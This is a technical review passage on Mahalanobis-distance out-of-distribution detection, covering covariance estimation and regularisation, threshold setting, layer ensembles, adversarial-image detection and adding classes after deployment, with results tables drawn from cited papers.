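A separate covariance matrix for each class has no inverse when the class has too few training images for the number of features. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so the limit is 499 features. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) gives this as a reason to share the covariance, but favors reducing the number of features first. In its experiments, up to 90% of the dimensions could be removed while keeping 99.5% of the information, which made separate covariances and other more general distributions usable.

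Sharing a covariance matrix introduces bias when the classes have different covariances. As Müller and Hein point out, the shared matrix is an average of the class covariances, weighted by the number of training inputs in each class. It may not match the covariance of any single class, and a rare class has little effect on it.

With one feature and two equally common Gaussian classes whose standard deviations are 1 and 2, the shared variance is 2.5. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs lies 3.3 units from each class mean and rejects 9.9% of the wide class but only 0.1% of the narrow one. It also accepts an OOD input three standard deviations from the narrow class's mean. More training data would not help, because the shared variance in this example is already exact.

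The same unevenness appears in real networks. Müller and Hein set the threshold for their SwinV2-B network to accept 95% of ImageNet test images, and found that the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. With 50 test images per class, rejecting 5% of the images at random would affect about 920 classes.

Müller and Hein write that attempts to use more general Gaussian mixtures as post-hoc detectors on ImageNet have been unsuccessful. Across their 44 networks, a mixture baseline had an average FPR95 of 56.3%, compared with 42.5% for the Mahalanobis score. This is only weak evidence about shared covariances, because the mixture also used rescaled features and its covariance type is unclear.

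### Small eigenvalues

The squared distance divides the squared offset along each eigenvector of the covariance by the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which is the variance in that direction. An offset of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 to the squared distance where the variance is 1, but 100 where the variance is 0.0001. Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) explain in *ReMaD* that such small variances are common because the training data may occupy only a small part of the feature space, and that inverting the covariance magnifies any noise in the unused directions.

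A small eigenvalue can also be genuine, as with the correlated pair of features in the previous section, and the large weight is then correct. The difficulty is that the smallest eigenvalues are also the ones that sampling error and rounding distort most. Each standard remedy changes the weights in its own way:

- The pseudo-inverse keeps $1/\lambda_i$ for eigenvalues above a numerical cut-off and gives the other directions no weight.
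- A ridge term adds a constant $\varepsilon$ to every eigenvalue, so that no weight can exceed $1/\varepsilon$.
- Shrinkage replaces each eigenvalue by $(1-\alpha)\lambda_i + \alpha\bar\lambda$, where $\bar\lambda$ is the average eigenvalue and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.
- Dropping components keeps only the directions with the largest variances.

The table gives the weights for a matrix with eigenvalues 5.99, 2, 0.01 and 0, whose average is 2.

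| Method | Weight at 5.99 | Weight at 2 | Weight at 0.01 | Weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain inverse | 0.17 | 0.50 | 100 | undefined |
| Pseudo-inverse | 0.17 | 0.50 | 100 | 0 |
| Ridge, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 0.16 | 0.48 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0.18 | 0.50 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Components covering 99% of variance | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The pseudo-inverse removes the division by zero but leaves the weight of 100 in place. It also gives the largest weight to a direction whose variance is just above the cut-off and no weight to one just below it. According to a comment in the code of AWS Fortuna, which uses the pseudo-inverse, a matrix can be singular in single precision but not in double. The same features can therefore give different scores depending on the precision. Another weakness, shared with dropping components, is that an input that differs from a class mean only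 in a discarded direction gets the best possible score.

The ridge term and shrinkage both avoid this, and they are equivalent for ranking inputs. Multiplying the whole matrix by a constant does not change the ranking, so shrinkage by $\alpha$ ranks inputs exactly as a ridge of $\varepsilon = \alpha\bar\lambda/(1-\alpha)$ does. In *COMBOOD*, Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues (2026) explain that the score is the plain Mahalanobis distance when $\varepsilon = 0$ and ranks inputs by Euclidean distance when $\varepsilon$ is very large. After rescaling every feature to variance 1, they found that $\varepsilon = 1$ worked well across their networks and datasets. This corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$, which is strong shrinkage. They used one Gaussian for all classes and mostly a different kind of feature, so the value may not carry over.

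A ridge has no effect if it is too small relative to the diagonal entries. PyTorch-OOD adds 0.000001 to the diagonal before any division by $N$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds this addition away whenever the diagonal entry exceeds 32, which is usual with tens of thousands of training inputs.

The Ledoit-Wolf method sets $\alpha$ from the data, using a formula that minimises the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) uses this method because the plain estimate is stable only when there are far more samples than features. However, an accurate covariance matrix does not guarantee an accurate inverse or the best detection.

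Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, isolated the effect of the covariance estimate. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to classify chatbot requests using five examples per class, 60 in all. The FPR95 was 75.4% when they estimated the covariance from those 60 examples, and 4.9% when they kept the same network but used the full set of about 30,000 examples for the estimate. The network's features could therefore already separate ID from OOD requests. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

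A set that large is unavailable in practice, so they compared estimators that use only the few examples at hand. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over 20 random training sets. The diagonal estimator keeps the variances and sets all covariances to zero.

| Dataset and examples | Plain estimate | Diagonal | Shrinkage, $\alpha = 0.1$ | Ledoit-Wolf | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 classes, 15 examples | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
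| SNIPS, 25 examples | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, 60 examples | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 94.3 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150, 750 examples | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 94.1 |
| CLINC150, 1,500 examples | 96.1 | 95.7 | 96.1 | 96.0 | 95.3 |

With very few examples, the score outperforms the MSP only if one of the three corrections is applied, and all three work about equally well. By 1,500 examples, about twice the number of features, the uncorrected estimate works as well as the corrected ones.

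Bolluyt and Comaniciu drop components instead, using a rule that needs no tuning. They keep the leading components that cover 99% of the within-class variance, or 95% if the eigenvalue at the 95% mark is still more than 1% of the largest. They tested the rule on three CLIP models, which are trained on captioned images, and did not retrain them on the target classes. The rule beat both the Euclidean and the plain Mahalanobis distance in 22 of 24 comparisons. CLIP models have many features that are irrelevant to a given task, so the gain may be smaller for a network trained on the target classes.

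### Many dimensions and few samples

The most direct criticism of the method concerns sampling error. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) drew training and test points from the same Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction, and fitted a mean and covariance to the training points. The test points lay further from the fitted model than the training points did, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions.

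For Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions, the average squared distance from a new point to a model fitted to $n$ points is $d(n+1)/(n-d-2)$. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 points, the typical distance is 57.8 for new points and 44.7 for training points. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that such a model can detect OOD inputs only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 points, the limit falls to about 50. They also tried the Minimum Covariance Determinant, an estimator that resists outliers, but it widened the gap between new and training points.

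Two features of the simulation limit how far it applies to real detectors. It used 5,000 points, the number of training images in one CIFAR-10 class, so the result applies to a separate covariance for each class; a shared matrix would use all 50,000 images. The simulated dimensions were also uncorrelated. When the researchers correlated 1,000 dimensions in the ID data but not in the OOD data, their measure of separation rose from 95 to 1,278.

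The local outlier factor (LOF) is an alternative that needs no covariance and no Gaussian assumption. It divides the average local density at an input's $k$ nearest training points by the local density at the input itself. A point's local density is the inverse of the average distance to its $k$ nearest training points. When a neighbour is very close, LOF replaces the distance to it with that neighbour's distance to its own $k$-th nearest point, which makes the densities more stable. The factor is near 1 for an ordinary input and about 3 for an input three times as far from its neighbours as they are from one another.

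Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2021), in *Why Out-of-distribution Detection in CNNs Does Not Like Mahalanobis*, compared the Mahalanobis score with the local outlier factor (LOF) in a simulation with two Gaussian classes of 1,000 training points each and an OOD cluster near one of them. At 1,000 dimensions, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 50%, while LOF stayed above 80%. The later paper repeated the comparison with a shared covariance, and the Mahalanobis score fell to chance level at 2,000 dimensions.

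Both failures occur where the number of dimensions equals the number of points available for estimating a covariance matrix, which is 1,000 for one class and 2,000 for both together. The estimated matrix is singular there, so these conditions are close to the worst possible. With 10,000 points per class, the Mahalanobis score came much closer to LOF. The simulations are good evidence against using a plain covariance estimate when $d/N$ is large, but not against the method when $d/N$ is small.

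The results on real features are harder to dismiss. Maciejewski and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features on CIFAR-100. They compared five scores, with these AUROCs in percent:

| Training set and OOD set | Euclidean | Diagonal, per class | Shared covariance | Full, per class | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 | 93.0 |
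| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 | 73.4 |

The shared covariance was the worst of the five on both near-OOD tests. Sampling error cannot be the main reason, because the shared matrix did worse than the separate ones despite having ten or a hundred times as much data. Differences between the classes or excessive weight on small eigenvalues are more likely causes, and more data would not fix either. Maciejewski and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, though LOF was never more than 2.4 points behind the best score in these four tests.

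Szyc and colleagues also put LOF into Lee and colleagues' full detector, which combines several layers, but left out its adjustment of the input image. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD, the AUROC rose from 90.5% to 92.4%. A variant with a separate LOF model for each class, based on the angle between feature vectors, reached 93.2%. For a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, with new ImageNet categories as OOD, the AUROC rose only from 93.7% to 94.2%, and the per-class variant fell to 92.3%. On easier tests the methods were nearly equal. Most of the ImageNet experiments used only the first 50 classes as ID data, so they provide little evidence of how LOF performs with a thousand classes.

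### Memory and computing time

LOF and other nearest-neighbour detectors have to store the training features. For ImageNet with 1,024 features, that is about 1.3 billion numbers, or 5.2 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Mahalanobis detector's memory does not grow with the training set. It stores 1,000 class means and one matrix, which take up about 2.1 million numbers, or 8 megabytes.

The difference in computing time is as large if the Mahalanobis code whitens each input first. Whitening an input by solving with $L$ takes about half a million multiplications, and computing its distances to 1,000 whitened means takes another million. An exact nearest-neighbour search takes about 1.3 billion multiplications because it compares the input with every training vector. Approximate search or a subset of the training data can reduce that number, with some loss of accuracy.

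Rajasekaran and colleagues nevertheless describe the nearest-neighbour detector as the faster of the two. Such claims can arise partly because both PyTorch-OOD and AWS Fortuna multiply by the full inverse matrix again for every class. With 1,000 classes, this takes about 1.05 billion multiplications per input, and the Gaussian score's advantage over an exact nearest-neighbour search almost disappears. Both methods are still fast enough for many uses. The detector of Rajasekaran and colleagues runs them in parallel and took an average of 5.4 milliseconds per image on ImageNet-scale tests.

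Fitting takes one pass of the network over the training data, and a nearest-neighbour detector also needs this pass. For ImageNet, building the covariance matrix adds about 1.3 trillion multiplications and factoring it adds less than a billion, and both steps are done only once.

### Setting the threshold

It would be convenient to set the threshold on the training scores, since they are already available. But training inputs lie closer to the fitted Gaussians than new ID inputs do, partly by construction. If the covariance is invertible and not regularised, the average squared distance of the training vectors to their own class means is

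$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(z_i-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z_i-\mu_{y_i}) = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d$$

This holds for any features, Gaussian or not, so the average training distance carries no information about how well the model fits new inputs.

The effect can be large even with a shared covariance and perfectly Gaussian features. With 2,048 features and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the squared distance averages 2,048 for training images and 2,136 for new ones. This gap of 88 is larger than the standard deviation of about 65, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the training images would reject about 40% of new ID images.

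Real networks add a second gap because they fit their training images more closely than new ones. Maciejewski and colleagues measured the difference between training and test distances on CIFAR-10 with Welch's t statistic, which divides the difference in averages by its standard error. The statistic was 8.8 for the shared covariance, 40.1 for separate covariances, and 8.9 for the Euclidean distance. Since the Euclidean distance uses no covariance, most of the difference for the shared covariance must come from the network. A training set as large as ImageNet nearly eliminates the error in the covariance but does not reduce this second gap.

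The threshold should therefore be set using ID inputs that were not used to train the network or fit the Gaussians. With 1,000 of these held-out inputs, the procedure above takes the 50th lowest score as the threshold. A new ID input is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001 scores, so the chance of rejecting it is at most 50/1,001, or just under 5%. This is an average over possible held-out sets. The true rejection rate varies from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points for sets of 1,000 and about 0.3 for sets of 5,000. The guarantee also requires the held-out inputs to come from the same source as the ID inputs the detector will see in use. For example, a threshold set on photographs from an old camera may be wrong for a new one.

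Held-out data is still needed to set the threshold. Gaussian theory supplies a chi-square cut-off, like the 5.99 used earlier for two features, but with many features this cut-off is sensitive to small errors in scale. With 1,024 features, 95% of squared distances should fall below about 1,100, which is only 7% above the average of 1,024. If the squared distances of new ID inputs were all 10% larger than the theory predicts, this cut-off would reject about 70% of them.

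The features of real networks often depart from the theory by more than this. Müller and Hein found that the features of several networks had much heavier tails than a Gaussian and that the feature vectors differed greatly in length. Suppose the squared distances of ID inputs still average 1,024, but half cluster around 655 and the other half around 1,393. The chi-square cut-off then rejects half of all ID inputs. Scaling the features to length one reduces such differences, but the threshold should still come from held-out data. Regularising the covariance matrix also changes the distances, so any change to the matrix requires a new threshold.

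### How many alarms are correct

Accepting 95% of ID inputs is a convention for comparing detectors, and it can be a poor choice in deployment. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD. The detector rejects 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, producing 495 false alarms. With an FPR95 of 25%, it catches 75 of the 100 OOD inputs. Only 75 of the 570 alarms, or about 13%, are correct.

Even a detector that caught all 100 OOD inputs at this threshold would raise the share only to 17%.

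For half the alarms to be correct with 75 detections, there could be at most 75 false alarms, so the detector would have to accept more than 99.2% of ID inputs. The lower threshold would also let more OOD inputs through, leaving fewer than 75 detections and allowing even fewer false alarms. The number of remaining detections depends on a part of the ROC curve that FPR95 does not measure, and the operator can estimate it only with examples of the OOD inputs expected in use.

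Setting such a threshold also takes more held-out data. Only seven or eight of 1,000 held-out ID inputs would score below it, too few to estimate its position reliably. With 20,000 inputs, about 150 would score below it.

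## Combining layers, perturbing inputs and adding classes

In addition to the procedure in the previous section, the detector that Lee and colleagues published in 2018 changed each input slightly before scoring it and combined scores from several layers. Both steps improved detection in their tests, but Lee and colleagues chose the settings using examples of the same OOD inputs that the detector then had to find. Most later work has dropped both steps. Lee and colleagues also used the fitted Gaussians to add new classes to a trained classifier, an idea researchers still use.

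### A small change to the input

The detector first finds the class mean nearest to the input. It then moves every pixel value by a small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction raises the Mahalanobis score:

$$\hat{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x M(x)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x M(x)$ measures how fast the score changes with each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each change. The network then processes the changed image $\hat{x}$, and the detector uses the score of $\hat{x}$ instead of the original image's score. ODIN does the same with the top softmax probability.

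For small $\varepsilon$, the new score is approximately

$$M(\hat{x}) \approx M(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The step therefore raises each input's score in proportion to how steeply the score depends on the pixels. This helps if ID inputs tend to get the larger increase. Lee and colleagues justify the step by experiment, but the Gaussian model gives no reason to expect larger increases for ID inputs. Suppose the only feature is a single pixel, with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The squared distance of a point at 2 falls from 4 to 3.61, and that of a point at 6 falls from 36 to 34.81. The distant point's score rises more, and the two points stay in the same order. The step doesn't help in this case, so its benefit in practice must depend on how the network turns pixels into features.

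The perturbation size $\varepsilon$ was chosen from 11 values between 0 and 0.2. Perturbing the input also makes the detector slower, because each input needs a gradient computation and a second pass through the network.

### A weighted sum over layers

The last layer mainly keeps the information that separates the known classes, while earlier layers keep more detail about the individual image. For a DenseNet (a type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues found that scores from earlier layers often detected OOD images from Tiny ImageNet and LSUN (a set of scene photographs) better than the score from the last layer. They had shrunk both sets to 32 by 32 pixels, so the earlier layers may have picked up traces of the resizing as well as differences in content.

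To combine the layers, the method takes the output at the end of each block of the network and averages each channel over all positions in the image, which gives one feature vector per block. It fits class means and a shared covariance to each block separately, so each block has its own score $M_\ell$, nearest class and perturbed copy of the image. The final score is the weighted sum $\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell$.

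Logistic regression sets the weights. It takes the block scores of ID and OOD example images and fits the model

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-b - \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell M_\ell(x)\right)}$$

A block whose scores do not help separate the two groups gets a weight near zero. The constant $b$ does not affect the ranking of inputs.

The weights also correct for differences in scale. As the previous section showed, the average squared distance of the training data equals the number of features, so in a ResNet whose four blocks have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, the averages range from 64 to 512. The larger distances also vary more from image to image, so an unweighted sum tends to depend most on the widest block.

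### How much each addition contributed

Lee and colleagues tested the additions separately on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set. All values are percentages.

| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ODIN | 96.7 | 13.5 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 93.9 | 45.5 |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 98.3 | 7.7 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 98.4 | 8.6 |
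| Mahalanobis with both | 99.1 | 3.6 |

The plain Mahalanobis score, the distance to the nearest class mean, beat the MSP but not ODIN, which accepted less than a third as many OOD images. Lee and colleagues report that their method outperformed ODIN in every test, but that result is for the full detector.

The comparison between the plain score and ODIN is also uneven, because ODIN perturbs its inputs and was tuned on OOD examples, while the plain score does neither. When both methods perturb the input, the Mahalanobis score reaches an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 96.7% for ODIN. Either combining layers or perturbing inputs gives most of the improvement by itself, and adding the other raises AUROC by less than one point. These results all come from a single far-OOD test.

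### Tuning on the inputs the detector must find

For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues tuned the layer weights and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the OOD dataset used for testing. The tuning and test images were separate, but, as with ODIN, tuning still used the same kind of OOD input as testing.

Lee and colleagues recognised this problem and repeated the tests with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make the classifier wrong, in place of the OOD examples. They made these images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel by one small step in the direction that increases the classification loss. The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images, for seven of the 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set.

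| Network and training set | OOD set | Tuned on OOD images | Tuned on FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 90.9 | 56.6 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 98.9 | 98.1 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 82.5 | 62.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 91.4 | 91.4 |

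In 12 of the 18 combinations the rate changed by less than two points, but in five it fell by 20 points or more. Lee and colleagues conclude that their method keeps its performance without OOD data and outperforms an ODIN tuned on OOD images. By this measure, it outperforms ODIN in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all have SVHN as the OOD set, and in the worst the Mahalanobis detector found 41.9% of the OOD images, compared with 62.7% for ODIN. An operator without OOD examples cannot tell in advance whether the tuning will work.

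Results with adversarial tuning also differ between papers. In *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection*, Zisselman and Tamar (2020) used the Mahalanobis detector, tuned the same way, as a baseline for a more flexible density model. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they report that it detected 66.5% of SVHN images and 38.4% of LSUN images, while Lee and colleagues reported 41.9% and 56.6%. With tuning on OOD images instead, the two papers' results agreed to within 0.1 points on both sets.

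Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, show that the weights depend strongly on the examples used to fit them. They fitted weights for the four blocks of a ResNet on one OOD set at a time and tested them on all the others. The early blocks got the most weight on one medical benchmark, the middle blocks on another, and the late blocks on ImageNet. Even two near-OOD sets for ImageNet led to different weights, so weights that suit one kind of OOD input can be wrong for another.

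### Why later work mostly uses one layer

The simplest way to avoid the tuning problem is to use only the last layer, which leaves no weights to choose. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (2021), a comparison of detectors across datasets, does this to avoid tuning on OOD samples. *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection* (Park, Hong and colleagues, 2021) also reports its main results from the last layer and uses no OOD examples for tuning.

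In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) kept both additions but used no OOD data. They gave every layer the same weight and chose the $\varepsilon$ that gave perturbed held-out ID images the highest average score. This assumes that a large increase in the scores of ID images will exceed the increase for OOD images, which ID images alone cannot confirm. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless found that choosing $\varepsilon$ this way maintained or improved performance for several scores.

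Later benchmarks weakened the case for combining layers. Zhang and colleagues compared the last-layer score with the layer ensemble, and the ensemble had the lower AUROC in all eight comparisons.

| Training set | Near-OOD, last layer | Near-OOD, ensemble | Far-OOD, last layer | Far-OOD, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.2 | 60.4 | 89.7 | 73.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 46.3 | 69.4 | 66.0 |
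| ImageNet-200 | 61.9 | 54.3 | 74.7 | 69.3 |
| ImageNet | 55.4 | 49.7 | 74.3 | 67.5 |

The ensemble performed slightly below chance on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A likely reason is that early layers respond to edges, colours and simple shapes, which near-OOD images share with the training data.

The same property is an advantage when OOD images differ from the training images in appearance. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a collection of medical-image benchmarks, ranks the layer ensemble first overall and the last-layer score fourth. It attributes the ensemble's success largely to changes in image appearance, which are prominent in these datasets and show up in early layers. There is therefore more reason to include early layers when the goal is to detect a change of scanner than when it is to detect new classes.

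Several recent methods combine layers without OOD examples. *TrustMix* (2026) averages the Mahalanobis distances from all blocks with equal weights and reports that, in deeper networks, this gives a better signal than the last layer alone. According to *MM++* (2026), an earlier method called X-Mahalanobis bases the weights on variances. *MM++* itself scales the feature vectors of selected layers to length one, joins them into a single vector and computes one distance from that. Krumpl and colleagues also join the features before fitting the Gaussians. Joining the features lets the covariance account for correlations between layers, which a sum of separate scores ignores.

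Results with other scores suggest that the benefit of combining layers depends on the network. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) used confidence scores instead of Mahalanobis distances and found that no single intermediate layer reliably improved on the last layer. However, combining layers steadily lowered the false-positive rate for CLIP models.

The original ensemble is now used mainly as a baseline. For example, *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) runs both the last-layer version and the ensemble, whose layer weights are learned from FGSM images.

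### Accuracy and imperfect training data

With the ResNet of Lee and colleagues, the nearest-mean classifier matched the softmax accuracy of 93.7% on CIFAR-10, 78.3% on CIFAR-100 and 96.7% on SVHN. They point out that a generative classifier trained from scratch usually does much worse than a softmax classifier. But here the Gaussians use features that softmax training has already arranged to separate the classes.

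Lee and colleagues also trained the ResNet on subsets of CIFAR-10 and on versions with random labels on some of the images. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC stayed high in both cases, while the AUROCs of MSP and ODIN fell.

Part of the reason may be that averaging limits the effect of wrong labels. Suppose 20% of the images get random labels, all classes are equally common and the features stay the same. Each class mean then moves 20% of the way towards the average of all the class means. The means still lie among the ID features, so an input far from all the training data still gets a low score. In the experiment, the network also learned from the wrong labels, which could change the features.

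The result for small training sets does not extend to sets of a few dozen examples. The previous section showed that the plain covariance estimate can fail at that size.

### Detecting adversarial images

Lee and colleagues used the same detector to find adversarial images produced by four attacks. FGSM takes the single step described above. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes several smaller steps of the same kind. DeepFool looks for the nearest image that the network classifies differently, and the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) balances keeping the change small against causing a wrong classification. FGSM reduced the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 24%, and each of the other three reduced it to below 1%.

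The main competitor was local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which uses the distances from an input to its nearest neighbours to estimate how many dimensions the data occupy around it. Both detectors used logistic regression to combine several layers, trained on 10% of the test images and their altered copies. The table gives the AUROC in percent for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the last two columns, tuning used only FGSM images, so the other three attacks were new to the detector.

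| Attack | LID, tuned on this attack | Mahalanobis, tuned on this attack | LID, tuned on FGSM | Mahalanobis, tuned on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| BIM | 96.3 | 99.6 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 88.5 | 91.6 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| CW | 82.2 | 95.8 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

Across both networks and all three training sets, the Mahalanobis detector beat LID in 23 of 24 tests with tuning on the attack being tested, and in all 24 with tuning on FGSM. After FGSM tuning, it still detected BIM and CW images well, but its score on DeepFool images fell by 13.5 points. These attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both.

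### Adding a class after training

A softmax classifier needs further training before it can recognise a new class. A classifier based on class means needs only one more mean, provided the existing features separate the new class from the old ones. Given examples of the new class, Lee and colleagues compute their mean $\mu_{C+1}$ and their covariance $\Sigma_{C+1}$, then update the shared covariance:

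$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{C+1}$$

This gives the exact shared covariance if every class has the same number of examples. Otherwise the correct weights depend on the class sizes. If $\Sigma$ comes from $N$ images and the new class has $n$, the exact update is

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{N\,\Sigma + n\,\Sigma_{C+1}}{N+n}$$

Suppose ten classes have 5,000 images each and a new class has 50. The equal-size formula gives the new class's covariance a weight of 9.1%, while the exact formula gives it 0.1%.

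The difference can make the detection threshold reject too many inputs from old classes. With 512 features, the covariance of 50 images has no variance in 463 directions, so the equal-size formula multiplies the shared variance there by 10/11. If the features are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, the average squared distance of an input from an old class rises from 512 to about 537. A threshold that used to reject 5% of such inputs would then reject about 20%.

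Lee and colleagues compared their Mahalanobis classifier with one that uses the Euclidean distance to the class means, and with a softmax classifier whose last layer they retrained whenever a new class arrived. They let the softmax classifier keep a few old images, enough to match the memory that the Mahalanobis classifier needs. They then added a varying bias to the scores of the new classes and plotted accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The table gives the area under this curve, in percent, after the last new class was added.

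| Original classes | New classes | Softmax | Euclidean | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CIFAR-100 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 32.7 | 32.9 | 40.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | 15.6 | 17.1 | 22.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 41.0 | 43.0 | 47.7 |

The Mahalanobis classifier was best in all three tests. Its lead over the Euclidean classifier shows that the covariance helps, since both use the same class means.

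Kaymak, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning After Model Deployment*, built a system that learns new classes while it is in use. A large pre-trained network, DINOv2, supplies the features and never changes. When the detector flags an input as OOD, the system asks a person for its label and updates the mean of that class. If the class already has $n$ examples and the new feature vector is $z$, the update is

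$$\mu \leftarrow \frac{n\mu + z}{n+1}$$

The shared covariance stays fixed after deployment, which removes the weighting problem and keeps new classes from changing the distances to the old class means. A new class becomes known after 30 updates. Until then, the system treats inputs close to the new class's mean as OOD and keeps sending them for labeling.

In their tests, Kaymak and colleagues made half the classes of each dataset available before deployment and introduced the other half later, with only 50 images per class. The table gives their results in percent for the version with the plain Mahalanobis distance. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of OOD inputs that the detector finds.

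| Dataset | Accuracy, classes added in use | Accuracy, Gaussians fitted to all classes at once | Accuracy, network retrained on all classes | F-score for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.5 | 97.0 | 93.2 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.1 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 79.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 81.8 | 81.9 | 85.9 | 78.3 |

Adding classes one image at a time lowered accuracy by less than one point compared with fitting all the Gaussians together. Retraining the whole network was better on two datasets but worse on CIFAR-10, where the original classes had 4,500 images each and the new ones only 50.

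In a version that uses the relative Mahalanobis score, Kaymak and colleagues also gave each new class its own covariance matrix. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 85.3% to 82.9%, a drop they attribute to the small number of images per new class.

Detection was weaker than classification, and Kaymak and colleagues acknowledge that better detectors may exist. They chose the threshold to make the two shares in the F-score similar, which requires labelled OOD examples. The results depend heavily on the pre-trained network. With a smaller one, DeiT-S, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 62.6%, about ten points lower than with retraining that network.

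## Which feature directions reveal unfamiliar inputs, and the relative score

The Mahalanobis score adds up deviations in every direction of the feature space, including directions that do not help separate ID from OOD inputs. Two studies reached opposite conclusions about which directions help. Kamoi and Kobayashi, using a far-OOD test, found the useful directions among those in which the training data vary least. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), using a near-OOD test, found them among those in which the data vary most. Their paper, *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, also introduced the relative Mahalanobis score, which removes the directions that all classes share.

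### One term per direction

The squared distance is a sum of terms $y_i^2/\lambda_i$, one for each eigenvector of the shared covariance, where $y_i$ is the offset from the class mean in that direction and $\lambda_i$ is the variance within classes. Over the training data, $y_i^2$ measured from each input's own class mean averages $\lambda_i$ by definition, so every term averages 1. A direction with tiny variance therefore contributes as much to the squared distance of a typical ID input as one with large variance.

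A direction helps detection if its term tends to be larger for OOD inputs than for in-distribution inputs. If the term averages 1 for both, it only adds noise. For Gaussian features, each term has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, and the sum of $k$ such terms has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2k}$.

### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

Kamoi and Kobayashi took a ResNet with 512 features, trained on CIFAR-10, and split the sum into two parts. One part used the nine directions with the largest variance, which account for about 70% of the variance within classes, and the other used the remaining 503. They also tried a class-blind score, which they call the marginal Mahalanobis score. It ignores the labels, fits one Gaussian to all the training features, and measures the distance to their overall mean $\mu_0$ with their total covariance $\Sigma_0$:

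$$D_0^2(z) = (z-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (z-\mu_0)$$

The table gives the AUROC in percent with SVHN as the OOD set.

| Directions used | Distance to nearest class mean | Class-blind distance |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.1 | 93.9 |
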